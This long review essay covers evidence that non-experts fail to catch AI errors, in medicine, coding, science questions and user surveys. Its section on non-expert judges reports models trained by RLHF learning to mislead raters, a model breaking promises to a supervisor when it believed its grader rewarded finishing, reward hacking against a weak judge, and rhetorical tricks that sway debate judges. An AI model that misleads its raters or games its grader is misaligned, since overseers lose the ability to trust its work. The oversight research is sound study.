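Expert endoscopists abandoned correct answers as often as non-experts when the AI was wrong, and they were less likely to accept its corrections when it was right. They seem to have been more suspicious of the AI but no better at spotting its errors. But this is a weak test of expertise, because the two groups were almost equally accurate without AI (71% for experts and 68% for non-experts). The numbers are also small and slightly puzzling, since the paper reports four experts and 18 non-experts, but the counts in its table would fit six and 16.

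With the AI's help, the endoscopists were right in about 74% of the tabulated decisions, so both groups would have done better by accepting all of the AI's suggestions. In interviews, they often could give no reason for ignoring the AI except that its answer "did not feel right". The dermatology doctors also scored slightly lower with the AI's help (82.6%) than the AI did alone, but much higher than they did unaided (70.8%).

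The dermatology doctors showed some ability to tell good advice from bad. They switched to the AI's answer in 64% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong, and gave up their own answer in only 35% of the cases where they were right and it was wrong. The cited passages seem to have affected how much they trusted the AI. Doctors who thought a passage supported the AI accepted more of its right answers and more of its wrong ones, while those who saw no support were more suspicious of both.

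It was reasonable for doctors to trust the AI more when a passage seemed to support its answer. The AI was right 93% of the time when most of the doctors who rated a question saw a supporting passage, and 66% of the time otherwise. But a passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer, and doctors in the field did not reliably notice when this was the case. Chanda and colleagues did not vary the passages at random, and they collected the ratings after the doctors had seen the AI's answer. A doctor already starting to doubt herself may have judged the passages more favourably, so the results don't prove that the citations misled anyone.

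Other research is mixed on whether experts follow AI less than novices do. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review, found 11 studies on how expertise affects clinicians' use of AI advice. In four of them, experts followed the advice less often than novices, and the other seven found no clear relationship. Those four studies would support the double curse only if the advice that experts rejected was mainly wrong. The mammogram experiment is better evidence, because experience made no difference to how often radiologists rejected correct suggestions.

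### What lay people make of medical answers

Patients usually read an answer as text, with no scan to check it against. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), by Shekar and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, examined how the public judges such answers. According to DHInsights, participants read three kinds: doctors' posts from an online health platform, AI answers that doctors had found accurate, and AI answers with errors or inappropriate recommendations. Without being told the source of each answer, participants on average rated the inaccurate AI answers at least as highly as the doctors' answers for validity, trustworthiness and completeness.

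Comparing an AI with doctors mixes up accuracy and style, so this result supports the detection claim less strongly than it seems to. A busy doctor may write two correct sentences where a chatbot writes four paragraphs, and readers may prefer the longer answer. Testing whether people can detect errors requires comparing their ratings of accurate and inaccurate AI answers. The accurate ones scored significantly higher than the doctors' answers on most measures, while the inaccurate ones scored only slightly higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Readers may therefore have noticed some difference in accuracy, but not enough to trust a doctor's answer over a wrong one from an AI.

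In ordinary use, a patient also has to describe her symptoms before she has an answer to judge. Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford studied the whole process in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked them which conditions might explain the symptoms and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home.

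When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in at most 44.2%, no better than the group without them.

In the transcripts, the chatbots named a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations, compared with 95% when they had the full scenario. People often left out important symptoms, which probably explains much of this drop. Only about a third of people's final answers included a relevant condition, which is a larger drop than the first. In about half of the conversations where the chatbot made a good suggestion, the user seems not to have recognised or remembered it.

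People did only slightly better than chance at choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested just over two conditions per conversation on average, and about 34% of these were right, so picking at random would also have been right about 34% of the time. People's final answers contained 1.3 conditions on average, of which about 39% were right. These models are now old, and a current chatbot would probably ask about missing symptoms, which would help, but the patient would still have to recognise the right suggestion.

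The models were right about what to do only 56% of the time, so recognising a good answer would have helped less on that question. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* reviews earlier studies of how well each decides whether and how urgently someone needs care. Average accuracy was between 58% and 70% for language models, and between 47% and 62% for lay people without help. Even a patient who followed every recommendation from models like these would often have gained little.

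### Code that works but isn't secure

Programmers can run AI-written code to see whether it works, but running it usually doesn't reveal security holes. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave people several security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

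Perry and colleagues' experiment supports the self-estimate claim better than the logic experiments by Fernandes and colleagues do, because AI made people's code worse but raised their opinion of it. In the logic experiments, people overestimated their scores equally with and without AI. The difference may lie in the task, because people have good reason to feel successful when their code runs without errors, even though this is little evidence that the code is secure. However, Perry and colleagues tested early assistants, and comparing people with and without AI doesn't show whether security experts would have noticed the holes.

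Later results on code quality are less alarming. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) describes an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues in which people programming in C introduced only about 10% more security bugs with AI suggestions than without. It also cites a 2023 replication in which 27% of an assistant's suggestions were insecure, down from 37% in the original study. As assistants improve, users will accept fewer security holes even if they get no better at spotting them.

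General programming experience may not help much with finding security flaws. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) describes research on programmers working without AI. Among 307 GitHub users, security differed with the years of experience they reported. But in a study of how people store passwords, years of Java experience had no significant effect. A programmer who has used Java for ten years can still be a novice at protecting passwords.

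Programmers also copied insecure code without AI. In a laboratory study of 54 Android developers, those who looked up answers on the website Stack Overflow wrote less secure code than those who used official documentation or books. Stack Overflow answers, like chatbot answers, typically include code that programmers can paste in and run, so they may see no reason to look further.

### Errors in answers about science

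Experts can describe what they notice in an AI's answer, which gives some idea of what a novice would need to know. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), specialists examined a language model's answers to questions about scientific papers. Five of them worried that plausible but wrong statements would mislead non-experts. No non-experts took part, so the study couldn't test whether they would be misled.

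Some of the errors the specialists found take more knowledge to notice than others. Some answers contradicted themselves, which any careful reader could notice. Another answer misreported test results, giving differences of less than 2% for one comparison and up to 16% for another, when the source gave a range of 1% to 14%. A novice could catch this by finding the right passage in the paper. Another compared older and newer studies in general terms but left out the main advance in method that the paper described. A reader who doesn't know what to expect would find this omission hard to notice, like the missing clause in the tenant's lease.

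## Experiments with non-expert judges in AI research

AI developers have their own reason to study the double curse, because they train chatbots partly on people's ratings. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these ratings, and the developer then trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters who don't know the rule about prepositions prefer "to my brother and I" because it sounds educated, the chatbot will learn to make that mistake.

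Unlike a user, a rater can't sensibly defer to a chatbot that knows more than she does, because her ratings are supposed to correct it. Researchers call the supervision of AI systems that know more than their supervisors "scalable oversight". In many of their experiments, they give a novice an expert's answer and try to help her judge it.

### Science questions that outsiders can't look up

Rein and colleagues (2023) had specialists write GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that a search engine would not easily answer. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from other fields got 34% of the questions right, even with full web access and an average of more than 30 minutes spent on each question. People who had or were pursuing a PhD in the subject got 65% right, or 74% excluding questions they later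 recognised as flawed.

Guessing among four options gives a score of 25%. Someone who knows 12% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 34%, and someone who knows 53% would score 65%. So half an hour of searching the web did little to make up for years of training.

Each question lists one right answer and three wrong ones, so choosing between them is a little like judging answers from four chatbots. But a chatbot also gives reasons, and a novice might find a flaw in those. The specialists wrote the questions to be hard for outsiders, so the results can't show how often novices would misjudge answers to the questions they normally ask.

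When GPQA came out, GPT-4 correctly answered 39% of a subset of 198 especially hard questions. Models have since far surpassed both the non-experts and the experts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) lists graduate-level science among the subjects that models have mastered.

### Learning to convince the raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when developers train models on the approval of raters who miss errors. People judged answers from two small, now very old models before and after training.

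In the reading task, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and the model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Wen and colleagues trained two versions of this model, one on ratings of similar arguments and one on chatbot users' general preferences. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

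| | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training | Judgements that were mistaken, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, trained on general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training made people approve of the answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often but hardly made the answers more accurate. In the first row, people ended up doing worse than chance.

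The trained reading models invented more believable evidence and contradicted themselves less. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow but passed the few simple tests people tended to try. Wen and colleagues had rewarded this model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, rather than using human ratings, after noticing that people judged programs in much the same way. When they rewarded models for being correct instead, the models misled people far less often.

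This is good evidence that training can exploit whatever raters fail to check, but it is weaker evidence for the double curse. The readers had the passage and the knowledge to understand it, but lacked the time to read it properly. Wen and colleagues also did not compare more and less skilled raters, so they couldn't show whether knowledge would have protected anyone.

More recent work suggests that training can also teach a model to aim for whatever its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, teaching one that its grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other the reverse. They then gave both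 copies coding tasks that could be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

A version from late in the run broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The model's belief about its grader therefore changed the rate of broken promises by 16 percentage points early in training and 78 later.

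The graders in this training were automatic, so the experiment didn't test whether the model would try to fool people. But if a model optimizes mainly for its grader's verdict, and the grader is a person who can't check the answer, a wrong answer that looks right will do as well as a correct one.

### A second model that writes criticisms

A list of possible mistakes can help a rater by letting her check particular claims instead of searching for errors herself. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to criticise summaries. The criticisms helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that people had planted to mislead readers. Larger models wrote more helpful criticisms, but their own summaries were harder to criticise.

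Training a critic raises the original problem again, because someone has to judge the criticisms. OpenAI researchers found a clever way round this, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*:

1. A paid reviewer takes code written by ChatGPT, inserts a subtle bug and describes it.
2. Models write several criticisms of the altered code, each quoting particular lines and explaining what is wrong with them.
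3. The reviewer ranks the criticisms. She knows about at least one real bug, because she put it there.
4. A reward model learns to predict such rankings, and the researchers train the critic to score highly.

The finished critic, CriticGPT, reads a question and an answer and writes comments, which a human reviewer can keep, edit or delete. It caught more of the planted bugs than reviewers working alone, although these reviewers typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and partly because they sometimes lacked specialised knowledge, such as familiarity with a particular software library. The double curse would explain only the second reason. Reviewers who used the critic wrote more thorough reviews than those working alone, and reported fewer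 imaginary bugs than the critic alone.

The critic also examined ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which contained no code. When it reported a problem, a second person read the answer together with the criticism, and in 24% of cases rated the answer much lower. Without criticisms, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison exaggerates the critic's benefit, because the 24% refers only to answers in which the critic had reported a problem. Some of the lower ratings may also have been undeserved, since a rater who can't check an answer may be unable to check a criticism of it either.

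Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) show in *Human-AI Complementarity* how much the kind of help matters. They asked crowd workers, who could search the web, to check factual claims in sentences written by Google's Gemini, and compared nine kinds of AI help with no AI help. The results below are for 280 sentences on which the AI fact-checker had low confidence in its verdict and was right only about 60% of the time.

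Workers without help judged 69.3% of these sentences correctly. Those who saw the AI's search results and quotations, but not its conclusions, got 73.3% right. They did better than unaided workers when the AI's hidden verdict was right and no worse when it was wrong. Workers who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict got up to 86% right when the verdict was right, but did worse than unaided workers when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

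So quotations helped people check, but verdicts made them more likely to defer. Once the workers had more practice, even quotations stopped helping, and the most detailed form of help made them less accurate. Practice had helped them more than any assistant, raising their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences from 75.1% to 82.7%.

### A debate between two models

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. This puts the judge in the position of Goldman's novice, who must choose between two experts. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than the truth when a capable opponent is looking for flaws.

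Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with questions about science-fiction stories:

1. The judge sees a question and two possible answers, but not the story.
2. Two copies of a model read the story, and each receives one of the answers to defend.
3. Over three rounds, they argue at the same time and then read each other's arguments. They can quote the story, and a program marks each quotation that really appears in it.
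4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks an answer.

For comparison, other judges used a format called consultancy, in which they questioned a single model that argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

| What the judge had | Right answers, human judges | Right answers, model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 60% | 48% |
| A single adviser | 78% | 54% |
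| A debate | 88% | 76% |

People who could read the stories had scored 89% on similar questions, so debate gave the human judges almost all the benefit of reading them. Khan and colleagues also found that the judges were right more often when they were confident. The judges had at least 75% confidence in about two-thirds of their judgements, and 94% of those were right.

Khan and colleagues also had models make several attempts at each argument and used the one most likely to persuade. The judges, which were other models, became more accurate when both debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive. This is worrying for ordinary chatbot users, who hear only one side, although the adviser in the experiment defended wrong answers half the time and an ordinary chatbot doesn't.

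Earlier attempts had been less successful. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not significantly help people with the same type of question. In 2023, Michael and colleagues got good results with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4.

### Tricks that work on judges

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether style could win a debate. They asked 369 people to read a debate between two models about a detective story, in which one model accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as unnecessary jargon, sheer length or a logical fallacy. On average, a trick moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was accusing the culprit.

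The effect is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one of six AI judges. Even so, people identified the culprit only 52% of the time on average, hardly better than guessing between the two suspects. They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing him spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

After giving their verdicts, 30% of participants correctly said which side had used a trick. These participants had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Recognising the trick may have protected them, but people may also be quicker to notice tricks in an argument they have already rejected. Among participants who explained their verdicts, those who mentioned physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, so it may help to know what kind of evidence to look for.

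Weak judges may be more accurate if the models they evaluate cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. The weakest AI judges were 6.3% more accurate with this format than with debate, while two stronger judges were about 3% less accurate.

Developers could also use debate during training, where a model has many chances to discover what fools its judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging its solutions. Without an opponent, the model won more and more approval while its answers got worse. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it,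 compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers.

In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge gave too much weight to length. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, but acknowledge that a critic may need more space to explain a complicated error.

### Missing access and missing expertise

Khan and colleagues turned their judges into novices by hiding the story from them, as many other debate researchers have done. This easily creates a gap in knowledge between the judge and the debaters, but it is an odd gap because a single quotation can close it. For example, if the question is whether a ship's captain knew about a leak, one debater might quote a line in which the captain orders the crew to keep quiet about it. The judge can understand that line as well as the debater can, so after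 reading it she is no longer a novice on that question.

On a GPQA question about a chemical reaction, by contrast, a debater could quote a textbook word for word, and a judge who knew no chemistry might still be unable to tell whether the passage applied to that reaction. Even the dermatology doctors tested by Chanda and colleagues often failed to notice that a cited passage didn't establish the AI's answer. So although quotations can make up for a judge's lack of access to information, they may not make up for the lack of expertise that the double curse is about.

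Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters had more information than the judges but not more skill. They also expect debate to need evidence the judge can verify, because a debater could otherwise invent a story in which the wrong answer was right. McAleese and colleagues call the hidden-story experiments a "toy setting", though a valuable one for early research.

Elasky and colleagues note that debate has less of an advantage when judges can see the passage, which suggests that debate helped partly by finding evidence for them. In their own experiments, AI judges saw everything and had to decide whether a stronger model had solved a programming or logic problem. A critic that could agree or disagree with the solution raised a combined score for recognising right and wrong solutions by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, and made no difference in the other two.

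The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less of its own checking after hearing the criticism. A single criticism was almost as useful as a longer exchange. This explanation of when a critic helps is plausible, but five pairings are too few to establish it. It suggests that the judge still needs to know enough to test a criticism.

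Results with human judges who can look things up are also weaker. Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of help, including a one-round debate in which one AI report argued that the sentence was accurate and another argued that it was not. Workers who saw the debate did no better than workers without help. The AI's wrong verdicts didn't mislead them, but they didn't benefit from its right ones either.

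Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of debate on people who lack knowledge, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They asked 507 non-experts about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms made of mirror-image molecules). About half the people in each group began with a false belief about their topic. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debaters had no text or other source to quote from that was withheld from the judges.

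| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, tested on a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Only the gain in the first row was statistically significant. That group started about ten points below the others, probably by bad luck, so it might have improved somewhat on a second attempt anyway through regression to the mean. But all four groups that read a debate did better afterwards and the group with a single adviser did not, so debate probably helped a little. Discussing the debate with other people added nothing, but combining individual verdicts by a vote that gave confident people more weight raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

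The debaters in this experiment were much stronger models than those of Khan and colleagues, yet individual judges ended up right 54% to 63% of the time, compared with 88% in the earlier experiment. The questions were different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But one would expect such a gap if quotations from a hidden story accounted for much of the judges' accuracy in the earlier experiment.

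## Observation and surveys of people using AI

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the questions and often the errors too. For *The Widening Gap*, Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024) instead watched 21 beginning programmers do a typical course exercise with ordinary AI tools, which made mistakes that no one had planted.

### Beginners writing a program

The students had 35 minutes to write a C++ program that reads whole numbers until someone enters 0, then reports whether more of them were positive or negative. They could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as people type. They said their thoughts aloud while an eye tracker recorded where they looked, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards. An automatic checker ran each program on test cases. The students' professor had used both tools in class since the first day and often discussed the tools'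 mistakes.

Ten students struggled in ways such as solving the wrong problem or sticking with a faulty plan, which the researchers attributed to poor self-monitoring.

| | Struggled (10 students) | Did not struggle (11 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the program | 9 | 11 |
| Average time | 23 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Copilot suggestions accepted | 32.5% | 25.1% |

(The paper gives 34.1% and 24.5% for the last row, apparently because it counts the student who never finished among those who did not struggle.)

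The stronger students knew what they wanted before they looked at a suggestion. One first named three variables, for the current number and the counts of positives and negatives. Copilot then suggested the loop the program needed. The student compared it with the instructions, accepted it and finished in five minutes. Another student ignored 18 of Copilot's 20 suggestions and finished in under seven minutes.

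One of the weaker students misread the task and set out to write a program that counted odd and even numbers. Copilot supplied most of the code. ChatGPT then identified some variables that had no starting value. This advice was useful, but the program still solved the wrong problem. The student reread the instructions several times before noticing the mistake.

Prather and colleagues suggest that the stronger students had begun to develop "negative expertise", or knowledge of what doesn't work, which let them dismiss bad suggestions quickly. This fits the detection claim, but the students did not all see the same suggestions. Copilot bases its suggestions on the code already written, so students who started well also got better ones. Four of the ten students who struggled accepted at most 22% of suggestions, below the average for those who did not struggle, so accepting too many can't have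 been everyone's problem.

### What the students believed

Several students' descriptions of how they used AI didn't match the recordings. One said they used ChatGPT "more like a personal tutor than an answer solver" and asked it for instructions without the full answer, but ChatGPT gave both. The student read the first instruction, scrolled down and copied the code, then asked the researcher, "How does a loop stop?" With more code from ChatGPT, the student's program passed every test.

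The researchers conclude that the struggling students finished with an "illusion of competence". This is the researchers' interpretation, since they did not ask students to estimate a score or test what students could do without AI. Some of the students' remarks suggest that they doubted their own competence. One who said that ChatGPT "acts like a teacher" also said, "I really don't understand code at all." Another, after looking at ChatGPT's solution, said, "I am a failure." The weaker students were not the only ones who misdescribed what they did. A student who had no trouble with the exercise denied using Copilot, although the recording showed them typing out its suggestions.

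A comparison with an earlier study supports the researchers' worry better than the interviews do. In that study, 31 students attempted the same exercise without AI. Eleven ran out of time, and all of them realised they couldn't solve it. With AI, only one student failed, and the researchers doubt that the other nine who struggled would have finished without it. If they are right, AI removed the clearest sign that a student was falling behind. The two studies used different students, so the comparison is only suggestive. But current AI would probably write this program correctly at the first request, and a student who copied it wouldn't even struggle.

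### Later studies of programming students

In *That's Not the Feedback I Need!*, Jacobs, Kempf and Kiesler (2025) tracked the eye movements of 11 students as they worked on six Python exercises. The students could ask GPT-4 Turbo for comments and read error messages from the compiler, the program that processes their code.

| | Little or no experience (6 students) | Some experience (5 students) |
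|---|---|---|
| Exercises solved, average | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| Share of viewing time spent on AI comments | 31% | 15% |
| AI comments that helped | 43% | 61% |
| AI comments the student could not understand | 22 of 107 | 1 of 64 |

The inexperienced students relied most on the AI's comments but got the least from them. For example, some comments required them to know what a loop was. They still rated the comments' helpfulness at 8.9 out of 10 on average. This may be a misjudgement, or they may have been comparing the AI with the compiler, whose messages helped them only 7% of the time and often went unread. The study also measured whether students understood the comments, rather than whether they could spot a wrong one.

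Larger studies have used chat logs. *Scaffolding Metacognition in Programming Education* (2025) collected 10,632 exchanges between a GPT-based assistant and 248 students in a beginners' course in Japan, and classified about a quarter of the exchanges. Students mostly asked the AI to explain error messages, correct their code or confirm that it was right. They seldom asked it to explain or improve code that already worked. When they asked for help with debugging or checking, over half of the replies contained the exact solution.

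Many beginners also leave the checking to the AI. The logs don't show how much they checked themselves, because a student who tests her program without mentioning it to the AI leaves no record of the test.

*Characterization and Effects of CS2 Learning with GenAI, Visualization, and Human Support* (2026) provides some evidence on what more advanced students believe. It compared three kinds of support in an algorithms course. AI raised students' confidence in their learning more than one of the alternatives did, but led to the worst quiz results of the three. Students who had tried all three tended to prefer that same alternative for most aspects of the task, so they had some awareness of what AI had failed to give them. Their higher confidence also doesn't show that they overestimated their scores.

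Studies beyond these courses have found the same difficulty. Qiao and colleagues reviewed 31 studies on using AI to understand code and found that novices had trouble both writing prompts and evaluating the replies, according to *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026).

### What students ask educational chatbots

*Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 500 conversations containing 12,650 messages. Four hundred came from optional chatbots that teachers had designed to guide students in biochemistry, medical science and data science. The other hundred came from a computer science course that encouraged students to use an unrestricted AI assistant for all their work. GPT-5 classified the conversations, and its ratings of individual exchanges agreed fairly well with human ratings.

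Students mainly sought answers in 92% of the unrestricted conversations and 66.5% of the guided ones. They explored ideas in 2% of the unrestricted conversations and 15.5% of the guided ones. Direct requests for answers were also common in the logs from Fernandes and colleagues' logic test. The guided chatbots probably account for some of the difference between the two groups of conversations, but the subjects differed too, and one of the guided tools was designed for practising past exam questions, where asking for answers is part of the exercise.

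Students used the optional chatbots most heavily around exams, and one chatbot got almost 60% of its semester's use in a single week. Experiments with rested volunteers don't reproduce exam pressure. A student with an exam the next day has less time to check an answer and may care less whether she could have produced it herself.

The paper overstates some of its other results. Its abstract describes students pasting in assignment questions word for word, but the paper concludes that such copying was rare, and human raters found no sign of dependence on assignments in 81% of the conversations they read. The paper also reports that students ignored the chatbots' guidance 49% of the time and directly demanded an answer 18% of the time. These percentages probably describe only the occasions when students resisted. The paper's resistance score counts a demand as 1 and ignored guidance as a half,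 so it would average above 0.4 if the percentages were shares of all the guidance, but it averaged about 0.22.

Kobler and colleagues present their findings as evidence that students misjudge their learning, but they measured neither what students learned nor how much students thought they had learned. A student who asks for an answer may know that she hasn't learned the method. The claim that students misjudge their learning rests on older psychology research, including Kruger and Dunning's 1999 experiments.

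The paper's closest evidence comes from another set of 100 conversations, in which students had rated their satisfaction with each reply. Satisfaction was unrelated to whether students explored ideas or sought answers, which is a good reason not to use it as a measure of learning. This result does not show the "satisfaction-effectiveness inversion" that the paper describes, which would require students to be more satisfied when they learned less.

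### What office workers report

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week for three real examples of how they had used it. The researchers discarded vague or repeated examples and kept 936, which ranged from writing emails to preparing leaflets for patients. Workers said they had thought critically in 59% of them. For each example, they also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, in their own ability to do it without AI, and in their ability to evaluate the result.

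Workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in themselves reported more. According to the researchers' statistical model, if a worker had a 59% chance of reporting critical thinking about a task, one extra point of confidence in the AI would lower that chance to about 42%. One extra point of confidence in her own ability would raise it from 59% to about 65%, and one extra point of confidence in her ability to evaluate the result would raise it to about 66%.

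Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish cause, so these results don't show that trusting AI makes people stop thinking. The effect may run the other way, because a worker who checks an answer and finds a mistake will probably lose confidence in the AI. Workers may also sensibly check less on tasks that the AI really does well.

Self-reported checking is especially weak evidence about the double curse, because people need to know a subject to judge whether they have checked an answer properly. The tenant who confirmed every line about her lease could truthfully report careful checking, although she didn't notice that a clause was missing. A lawyer who saw the gap in ten seconds might not count that as critical thinking. Self-reports could therefore make novices look more careful than experts. Confidence in one's own ability can't replace a measure of knowledge, since the double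 curse predicts that some novices will be confident. Nobody examined the AI's output in the survey's examples, so the survey can't show whether the workers who reported more thinking caught more errors.

"Critical thinking" also covered more than checking. Some workers gave rewriting a prompt or changing the tone of an email as examples. Their written answers are more informative than the yes-or-no question:

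- 114 of the 319 described comparing the AI's answer with outside sources or their own knowledge.
- 23 described checking the sources that the AI itself cited.
- 58 mentioned obstacles to inspecting an answer, such as not knowing enough about the subject.

A concert director noticed that the AI's suggested repertoire was too American, which required knowing the local audience. A nurse compared a leaflet about diabetes with her hospital's guidelines. Another worker wrote that with translation or mathematics, it is hard to tell whether the AI is right if you don't know the topic. That worker lacked the knowledge to detect errors, as the double curse describes, but was aware of it. Others doubted their own ability to write a legal letter or check grammar, and accepted the AI's version by default. They may have missed errors, but they didn't overrate their own ability.

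### How often people say they check

Two surveys from April 2026 differ widely on how many AI users rarely or never check the answers they get. The security company F-Secure (2026) found that 35.5% rarely or never check a chatbot's answers, 34.6% sometimes do and 29.9% regularly do, although almost 90% said that checking was fully or mostly their own responsibility. In Clear Spark Digital's survey of 2,127 American adults, about 12% of AI users said they rarely or never verify what AI tells them, according to National Law Review's *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI*. The radio station Q92.3 reported that 17.4% of AI users in the same survey said they always do.

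The gap between 35.5% and 12% is a reason not to take either figure literally. "Checking" might mean reading a medical guideline or glancing at a search result, and someone who always checks drug doses but never film trivia has to pick a single answer. The same people might also answer differently if the options started with "always" instead of "regularly".

People's methods of checking AI answers vary in how independent they are of the AI. In the Clear Spark survey, 72% of AI users said they turn to Google, and 46% said they check the sources that the AI provides. Neely (2026) reports in *Fluency should raise the standard of proof* that a third of F-Secure's 1,500 respondents had asked AI to check AI. Neely calls this "the same voice agreeing with itself", which is fair only if they asked the same model.

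The most common reason people gave F-Secure for not checking an answer was that it "sounded right" (47.3%). Confident prose may have taken them in, but an expert would give the same reason for accepting an answer that agreed with what she knew. Frequent use doesn't seem to make people more careful. Among those who used AI heavily and for many purposes, 59.7% accepted answers unchecked, compared with 28.6% of those who used it only for unimportant tasks. Neely concludes that familiarity "lowers the guard", but it is at least as likely that people who trust AI choose to use it more.

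A low rate of checking doesn't always mean that people believe what they read, since someone who doesn't intend to follow advice has little reason to check it. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information. Only 12 of the 63 had cross-checked the information, and only 30 had followed the advice. Both rates were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums and social media.

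### Checking in chat logs

Conversation logs don't rely on people's memories. Anthropic (2026) used its AI to look for signs of careful use in 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. About one in eight produced something like a document or a working program. In these conversations, people gave more instructions than in the others. For example, they were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal. But they were 3.7 points less likely to check facts, 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context.

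Anthropic suggests that polished work may look as if it needs no checking. It also notes that people may have tested the programs or shown the documents to colleagues, which the logs wouldn't record. The sample excluded short exchanges, so it probably missed many people who accepted the first answer and left. The logs don't show what users knew about the subject, so we can't tell from them whether novices or experts questioned Claude more often.

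In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise a study and being told that poetry improves memory by 27%. Illingworth had written the study, which was about poetry workshops on environmental change and did not examine memory. Illingworth noticed the error immediately and doubts that anyone else could have spotted it from the summary. Another reader could have found it by opening the study, but would have needed a reason to. People can only tell such stories about errors they caught, so we can't tell from them how many errors people missed.

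## Trials of ways to restore self-monitoring

Asking someone "Are you sure this is right?" doesn't teach her any grammar, but it may prompt her to use what she already knows. If a chatbot asked the letter-writer this, she might try the sentence without the brother, hear that "send the tickets to I" is wrong, and keep "me". A tourist with a Slovenian translation she can't read has no similar test. At best, the question would remind her that she can't judge the translation and should ask somebody who can.

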